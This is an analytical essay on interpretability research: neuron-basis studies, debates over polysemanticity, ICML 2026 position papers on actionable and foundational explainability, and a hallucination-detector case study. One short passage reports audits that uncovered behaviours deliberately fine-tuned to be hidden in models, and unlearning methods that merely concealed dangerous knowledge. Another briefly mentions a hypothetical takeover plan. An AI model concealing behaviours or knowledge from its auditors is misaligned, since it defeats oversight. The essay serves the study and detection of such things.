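Tigges and colleagues also tested whether weak activations matter. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's choice to focus on strong activations. However, the increase is an average over ordinary text, so it could hide a large effect on a few rare inputs.

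AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text. It was right 95% of the time. The test is fairly easy, since a description as vague as "American states" would distinguish many passages about Colorado from random text.

A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The test resembles the one Gao recommends for explanations of whole circuits, and it partly answers Nanda's objection, because a loose description would predict activations poorly. The agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

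### Anthropic's study of what neurons contribute

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a separate study that Anthropic published on 23 November, looks less at what activates a neuron than at what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Judged by the inputs alone, the neuron would seem clearly polysemantic. An earlier automated description, based on the texts that activate the neuron, doesn't mention John.

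Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read what a neuron adds. The lens translates a vector into words by estimating how a change in a middle layer affects the output, averaged over many positions in many texts. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

The words "at once" matter because the John neuron passes by contributing one thing, although a password cracker and an evangelist share only a name. Nanda could accept the result and still call the neuron polysemantic. The 1% figure is compatible with Cammarata's audit but doesn't confirm it, since the two studies counted different things in different models. The lens is also imperfect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute so much noise that they corrupt the average, and they propose a version that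 mostly discards those positions.

Shone and Dunlap also address two other reasons researchers had moved away from neurons. One was that representations seem to change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. By moving neurons' outputs to other layers, they found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The other was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed this and usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

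### From a neuron's job to a model's behaviour

Knowing what the John neuron contributes helps a developer predict the effect of switching it off. But the developer still can't tell from its activity alone whether the model is discussing the Bible or breaking into an account, because that depends on which other neurons are active. Nanda raised the same difficulty with a more fanciful example, reported by Hindustan Times, in which a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside one for socks. Nanda doubts that researchers could ever guarantee that their understanding is complete.

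A model with a million neurons has two million poles. If 2 to 4% of these are not understood, 40,000 to 80,000 poles remain unexplained. The neurons can also form about 500 billion pairs. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor*. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, since researchers can know what most of the parts do and very little about how they work together.

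Cammarata replies that understanding accumulates, as in a crossword, where every solved clue limits the answers to others. Larger models should help, because their neurons have narrower jobs. Cammarata therefore thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than searching for one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts. The essay calls the strongest form of this claim highly speculative.

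Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks, choosing them by their descriptions and using them without any training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also done worse than trained probes when researchers already knew what to look for. In steering, however, neurons did about as well as trained methods.

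Studying neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned into models. It also helped to show that most of the tested methods for removing dangerous knowledge seemed only to hide it. The audits compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original, which greatly narrows the search. A developer worried about something a model learned in pretraining has no earlier version to compare it with.

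## Two 2026 proposals for judging interpretability research

The field has no accepted standard for progress, so Cammarata and Nanda could agree on what a neuron responds to and still disagree about how much the finding mattered. Two position papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) proposed standards. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to judge a study by what people can do with its findings. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues want the field to prioritize its definitions and evaluations over producing more methods, though they don't ask researchers to pause method development.

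Many of the authors had taken part in earlier disputes. Wallace and Wiegreffe, who took opposite sides in the argument over attention, both worked with Orgad, as did Barez, Geva, Mosbach and Saphra. Rudin, who had urged courts and hospitals to stop explaining black-box models, worked with Moshkovitz.

### Judging research by what people can do with it

Orgad and colleagues call a study actionable if it produces insights about a model that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". An action is a decision that someone would not have made without the insight. Suppose a developer learns from an explanation that a film-review classifier labels any review containing "but" as negative, and adds training reviews that correct this. The explanation is actionable unless the developer would have added the same reviews after seeing the error rate. An explanation that only helps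 other researchers draw better heatmaps is not actionable.

Actionability varies along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify an action, from "this could help with safety" to exact instructions with code. Validation is how much evidence they have that the action works. For example, a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues described a transformer's feed-forward layers as a kind of memory. It scores low on both because it recommended no particular action. Later researchers used the idea to edit facts stored in a model and measured the results, so their work scores high on both.

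Orgad and colleagues think too little research reaches that corner, and they blame three barriers. Conferences accept papers that offer only a new method, while reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Many studies use small models and predict a single token, although people use language models for long answers. The methods also require specialist skills and access to a model's parameters, which the companies with the most powerful models usually keep private.

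As evidence of the problem, they cite Mosbach's finding that the field's influence on NLP has been mostly conceptual. They also report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. That figure is hard to interpret because the people who submitted were probably unusually interested in applications, but the reviewers were probably also unusually strict about them.

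The most demanding proposal from Orgad and colleagues is to compare interpretability methods with simpler alternatives. Researchers often compare them only with one another, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". Under the proposal, someone who uses SAE features to make a model refuse dangerous requests would compare the result with an instruction in the prompt and with light fine-tuning, and credit the SAE method only with what it adds to these. AxBench had already shown how much such a comparison can change the assessment of a method.

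One objection to this demand is that it favours methods that explain nothing. Critics of proxy tasks made the same objection to Nanda's team, among them the blogger Yogesh in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. The objection is fair for studies that aim at understanding. A prompt can't be compared with an explanation of how a model adds two numbers, because it makes no claim about the computation. But when researchers present their method as a way to change a model's behaviour, developers need to know how it compares with prompting.

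The paper ends with a checklist for researchers:

- State a specific problem that the work should help to solve.
- Identify who could act on the findings.
- Say what decision or change the findings make possible.
- Carry out that change and measure its effect.
- Use large models and realistic data.
- Check whether the result beats prompting and fine-tuning, holds for other models and settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact and gives the intended audience useful explanations.

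*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a companion post, illustrates the first point. A researcher might ask why a model makes things up when answering medical questions, and use the findings to make it do so less often, instead of setting out to "analyze attention patterns".

### Definitions and evaluation before more methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field should have established what explainability methods are meant to achieve before developing them. They identify four connected challenges.

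The most basic problem is that researchers have not agreed on what an explanation, a "concept" or a correct feature attribution is. Methods also have settings with no clear meaning. For example, someone who trains an SAE has to choose how sparse its features should be, but no theory connects that choice to what the features explain. Moshkovitz and colleagues contrast this with counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would reverse a decision. If a lender tells an applicant that €3,000 more income would have led to approval, anyone with access to the model can check the claim.

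The next challenge is to specify which properties an explanation needs. Faithfulness is usually one of them, but researchers test it in ways that measure different things. Moshkovitz and colleagues think this prolonged the dispute over attention. Faithfulness alone is also rarely enough. In their example, a heatmap correctly highlights a mammogram lesion that the radiologist had already found, but gives no information about risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next.

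The third challenge is evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted experiments with people to establish which formal properties of explanations matter, and Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers still optimise such properties without checking whether they matter. They propose treating each property as a hypothesis about what helps with a particular task. If radiologists make better decisions with shorter explanations, researchers can justifiably use length as a measure in radiology without running a new experiment each time, though it might be a poor measure for debugging.

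The last challenge is application, because most methods show something about a model without specifying who can change what in response. A developer can alter the training data, but a doctor may want to impose a safety rule without having the authority to retrain the model.

Their checklist has five points:

- Definition: the paper says precisely what it wants to explain, to whom and for what use.
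- Falsifiable claims: some experiment could refute the main claim.
- Faithfulness: the paper tests it in a way that fits the stated aim. A convincing picture is not a test.
- Application: the paper describes a concrete real-world use. "Helps trust" is too vague.
- Evaluation in context: people use the explanations in the intended setting. If this is impossible, researchers may use an automated measure that someone has validated for the task.

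*Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) says that a paper isn't bad if it misses some of these points, and admits that its authors' own papers don't necessarily satisfy them. Falsifiability may be an exception, since Srinivas advises researchers to consider removing any claim that isn't easily falsifiable.

### A survey of 617 papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues support their diagnosis with two surveys. For the first, they searched abstracts from three large machine-learning conferences for words such as "interpretable", then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick out the papers that were mainly about explaining models. This left 617 papers, and they used Gemini to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed. In an appendix, they repeat the exercise for ACL 2025, an NLP conference.

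| What the paper claims | Machine-learning conferences | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A new method as its main contribution | 77% | 66% |
| A formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% | 4% |
| Experiments on faithfulness | 56% | 55% |
| A user study | 11% | 20% |
| A demonstrated practical effect | 76% | 86% |

To check Gemini's accuracy, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from roughly 70% to 96%. The checks also average little more than one per distinct question, so they provide almost no evidence of how well Gemini recognises a formal definition.

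Errors at this rate could badly distort the small percentages. If Gemini gave the wrong answer to each question 12% of the time, it would report a formal definition in 12% of papers even if none contained one, and that is about what it did report. The same error rate would turn a true figure of 86% for new methods into the reported 77%. The exact numbers are unreliable, but new methods are clearly far more common than formal definitions.

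A larger problem is that the survey includes much research the paper does not criticise. Moshkovitz and colleagues direct their argument at post-hoc explanations, but Gemini classed only about 25% of papers as mainly about these and about 50% as mainly about models designed to be interpretable. Moshkovitz and colleagues also exempt studies of model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding, but still count them in the survey. The share of papers with formal definitions could be higher or lower than 11% among those they criticise.

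The paper's stated period is 2023 and 2024, but its detailed results include the ICLR 2025 conference, which appears to account for over a quarter of the papers. The averages also weight each conference equally, however many papers it contributed. Neither choice makes much difference. Weighting the conferences by size changes the four main figures by less than one percentage point.

The ACL results matter most for language models, but they are uncertain. Moshkovitz and colleagues say they analysed 108 papers, but the percentages in the table fit a total of 56. If the total is 56, 11 papers reported user studies, and the underlying rate could be from about 11% to 32%. Only two papers had a formal definition. The complaint about definitions therefore seems at least as justified in NLP as elsewhere, while the complaint about user studies may be less justified there.

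The paper opens by claiming that explanations rarely influence real work, yet three quarters of the papers it surveyed claimed to show a practical effect, such as finding errors or improving a model's performance. Both statements can be true, because an effect in an experiment is different from adoption by a hospital or a company. But Gemini recorded only what the papers claimed about themselves, so the survey can't show how often anyone used the results.

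### What 34 users of explanations said

The other survey covered 34 people who had used post-hoc explanations in a recent project. The paper calls them researchers and practitioners, but 24 worked in academia and only six in industry, so the survey is weak evidence about what companies do.

Fifteen of the 34 (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Eight had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct. Five of these eight expected the explanations to be correct because they matched their existing beliefs, the mistake that Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithfulness and plausibility was meant to prevent.

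The respondents' choice of methods was no more systematic. Feature attribution was the most common approach, but the 24 people who used it named 16 different methods. When asked why they had chosen a method, 18 said it was easy to use or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and only 10 mentioned rigorous research.

Even so, 15 said that explanations had helped them significantly, and another 11 said they had helped moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations could help more if the research had better foundations. They acknowledge that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. The second possibility is a serious concern because ratings of explanations did not predict their usefulness in experiments by Hase and Bansal.

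About half of the respondents used explanations for debugging, where a developer can test an explanation by trying the repair it suggests. If a heatmap leads a developer to suspect that a classifier relies on the word "but", the developer can change the training data and see whether the errors disappear. The explanation can help even if the developer has no general way to check its quality, so the lack of foundations may be less of an obstacle for such uses than Moshkovitz and colleagues think.

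### Both checklists applied to a hallucination detector

Applying both checklists to the same paper shows how far they differ. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a detector for names, dates and citations that a language model has made up. Orgad and colleagues cite the paper as an example of actionable work, so it should do well on their checklist.

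Obeso and colleagues had models write long factual answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each name, date or other checkable item as supported or not. With these labels they trained a linear probe,

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

where $h_i$ is the model's activation vector at token $i$, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the token belongs to something made up. The probe runs while the model writes, so a program can highlight doubtful words or stop the answer.

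On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the best of three methods based on the model's uncertainty. In a separate test on whole sentences from long answers, the researchers asked two Llama models whether a sentence they had written contained a hallucination. Their answers scored between 0.58 and 0.68, and fine-tuning the models for the question helped only marginally.

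The table calls the list by Orgad and colleagues "actionability" and the one by Moshkovitz and colleagues "foundations".

| Requirement | Checklist | Does the detector meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A specific problem, precisely stated | Both | Mostly; the task is precise, but what counts as an "entity" is flexible |
| A named audience | Both | Partly; medicine and law serve as motivation, with no particular user |
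| Claims that an experiment could refute | Foundations | Yes |
| A test of faithfulness | Foundations | No |
| A concrete use | Both | Yes, flagging doubtful items or declining to answer |
| The proposed action carried out and measured | Actionability | Yes |
| Large models and realistic data | Actionability | Mostly |
| Better than prompting and fine-tuning | Actionability | Yes |
| Holds for other models and settings | Actionability | Yes |
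| Leaves other abilities intact | Actionability | Yes; the linear probe changes nothing in the model |
| Tested with the people who would use it | Foundations; actionability in a weaker form | No |

This paper is very good by the actionability checklist, with one clear gap. It meets three of the five points on the foundations checklist, if one is generous about the definition, but fails on faithfulness and on evaluation with users.

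Obeso and colleagues did not test faithfulness by changing the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the model would then make up more or less. They found that a detector built on one model works almost as well on text written by another, with the AUROC usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower, and concluded that the detector mostly picks up general signs of factuality. Highlighting may therefore indicate that a citation is probably false without showing anything about how the model came to write it.

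Whether this is a fault depends on what the highlight is meant to show. In a footnote, Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that faithfulness may be unnecessary when someone only wants to know whether to rely on an answer. By that exception, the detector is acceptable as a warning, though it would fail as an explanation. Orgad and colleagues include a test of causal faithfulness among their more detailed measures but leave it out of the short checklist. A researcher who followed only the checklist could produce something useful and wrongly conclude that it explains the model.

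The lack of a user study matters more. The best version of the detector catches about 70% of false items when it wrongly flags 10% of true ones. Suppose an answer contains 100 names and dates, 20 of them false. The detector would flag 14 of the false ones and 8 true ones, and miss 6 false ones. Readers who looked up the flagged items would be better off, but readers who assumed that unflagged items were true would trust the 6 missed errors more than before. Experiments on explanations have found both kinds of effect, and we can't predict from an AUROC which would occur here.

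Obeso and colleagues did test an automatic use of the probe. On short factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping an answer whenever the probe's score was high improved the model's accuracy, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of its correct answers. The researchers call this impractical for real use. Evidently, a paper can meet the requirement to carry out an action and measure it even if the action turns out not to be ready.

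The foundations checklist also has a gap, because it includes no comparison with simpler methods. Researchers could define their aim, test faithfulness and show that readers do better with their explanations than without them, and still have a method that works less well than asking the model. Neither checklist covers the quality of the labels, although every score in the study depends on them. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels in 42 of 50 cases.

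A second paper shows why nobody should add up the ticks. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence about Mary and John. According to the paper, the circuit's attention heads find all the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the remaining name. The paper sets three requirements for a circuit: it performs the task as well as the whole model, contains every component the model uses for the task, and contains nothing irrelevant. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the activations of everything outside it with averages from sentences with three unrelated names, and reported that the circuit failed the hardest tests.

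This paper meets three of the five foundations points: definition, falsifiable claims and faithfulness. Wang and colleagues explain a mechanism but offer no application and have no users. The detector also meets three points, although Obeso and colleagues offer a use for it without explaining the mechanism. The circuit does badly on the actionability checklist because the work uses a small model and 15 sentence templates, and proposes no action. Orgad and colleagues place it low on both of their dimensions, but they call such exploratory work "imperative" for the field.

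### Objections from science, history and safety

Bau's essay in defence of curiosity makes the most obvious objection to judging research by its uses, which is that basic science needs freedom. Orgad and colleagues reply that they want to track actionability without requiring it of every study. They add that applications help science, because a finding that works in practice is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis.

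The reply is only partly convincing. They also want actionability to be a "core evaluation criterion" and the community to reward it. Little will change unless reviewers take that seriously, in which case exploratory papers will lose places to applied ones. The 2021 account of feed-forward layers as a memory would have scored low, although people soon used it to edit models. The criterion would do less harm if reviewers gave credit for tested applications without marking down papers that make no practical claims. The argument that applications confirm findings is also weaker than it sounds. The hallucination detector works, but its success explains little about why models make things up.

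One possible objection to Moshkovitz and colleagues is that methods often come before theory. Engineers built successful neural networks long before anyone could explain why they worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that those engineers could see their progress, because each new network made fewer errors on shared tests. Explainability research has no such signal, they argue, so more methods would only add to the confusion.

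This is a good answer, and the experience with SAEs supports it, since Nanda's team could learn so little from better reconstruction scores about whether the method was working. But it is mainly an argument for better evaluation. Computer vision advanced without a formal definition of a cat because people had labelled millions of pictures and everyone accepted the labels. Srinivas hopes that explainability research will find its own ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures used as a common test in computer vision. That will be much harder, since nobody can look at a language model and label how it reached an answer. A common test would also conflict with the paper's own advice against a single universal benchmark, which is based on how much tasks and users differ.

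To the objection that quick, informal methods bring benefits now, Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that neglecting long-term research is shortsighted and that careful principles may lead to larger advances later. This is a prediction without evidence, and their own respondents had mostly found the informal methods helpful. Both kinds of work could reasonably continue side by side.

Some researchers think safety is the only goal that matters, and that improving performance is dangerous because it speeds up the development of powerful AI. Orgad and colleagues respond that they prefer a broader framework that serves users through both safety and performance, but they don't answer the worry. One of their success stories is that the discovery of induction heads influenced Mamba, a newer architecture for language models. Someone who fears faster progress would see this as a harm of interpretability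 research. People with that view could still use the checklist by restricting the problem in its first point to safety, but they would need to add an entry for possible harm.

### Outside responses

Jessica Hullman, who studies how people make decisions with data, thinks that even Orgad and colleagues leave the most important term, "concrete task", vague. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, she argues that researchers must specify a decision problem before a task counts as concrete: what is uncertain, which actions are available, what information the person sees, how each outcome is scored and how often each case occurs.

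Take a reader who accepts or rejects each citation in a model's answer. Let $s$ be the truth about a citation, $a$ the reader's action, $x$ the available information and $u$ the score. The most that the information could be worth is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid x]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

The left-hand term is the average score of an ideal reader who makes perfect use of $x$. The right-hand term is the best score possible without looking at individual citations. Suppose each correct decision earns one point and 5% of citations are false. A reader who accepts everything scores 0.95. If the ideal reader scores 0.97, no explanation of $x$ can add more than 0.02 to that score, and an experiment will probably find no benefit however good the explanation is. If half the citations are false and the ideal reader scores 0.90, the possible gain is 0.40. Researchers can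 calculate the possible gain before recruiting participants.

Hullman also criticises studies in which participants and researchers use different scoring rules. For example, a lawyer may consider it far worse to accept a false citation than to reject a real one. If the researchers count both errors equally, they will mistake the lawyer's caution for poor use of the detector. Neither checklist would catch this error, because the study would have a clear task and real users.

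This is the most useful of the responses, since it turns a slogan about concrete tasks into something researchers can calculate. But it requires a known truth and a representative set of cases, and the safety researchers who worry about future systems have neither. A commenter on *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, an earlier post by Hullman, raised another limit. An AI adviser might correctly predict that a student would regret studying physics, and explain that the physics department mistreats women. Some students would then enrol out of indignation. The original score would rate their decision as bad, even though they had learned something from the explanation that changed what they wanted. Hullman agreed that a full account of explanations should cover cases where researchers have specified the wrong decision problem.

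*is interpretability for control or for science* (2025), a post about the workshop on which Orgad and colleagues drew, reports that a panellist told people who didn't value scientific understanding to "go add more GPUs or something". The audience applauded, and the panel then agreed that matters were more complicated. The post attributes the lack of practical results to a shortage of domain experts. It also describes a talk by Eric Wong, later one of Orgad's co-authors, about projects with two specialists in astronomy and three in healthcare. The actionability checklist includes identifying an audience but not working with it, and a researcher working alone may not know which findings a surgeon could use.

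In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) use "actionable" differently, to describe a definition from which one can derive rules for building models. They believe that existing definitions don't allow this, and that a better one would need only four symmetries, which are changes that leave some property the same. This is the kind of formal work that Moshkovitz and colleagues found in so few papers, but a doctor could not act on it directly.

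Some proposals would join the two approaches. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want interpretability to help judge models, for instance by detecting a faulty mechanism behind a correct answer. They argue that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive to serve this purpose. Lee and Barez also co-wrote the paper on actionability, whose short checklist includes neither falsifiability nor prediction.

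Researchers use both checklists when they write or review a paper, but later findings can undermine its claims. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) therefore proposes a public platform for replications, partial results and corrections, with a system that tracks which arguments each claim depends on. If someone showed that a popular probing test needed a stricter baseline, readers could find the earlier claims that relied on the test.
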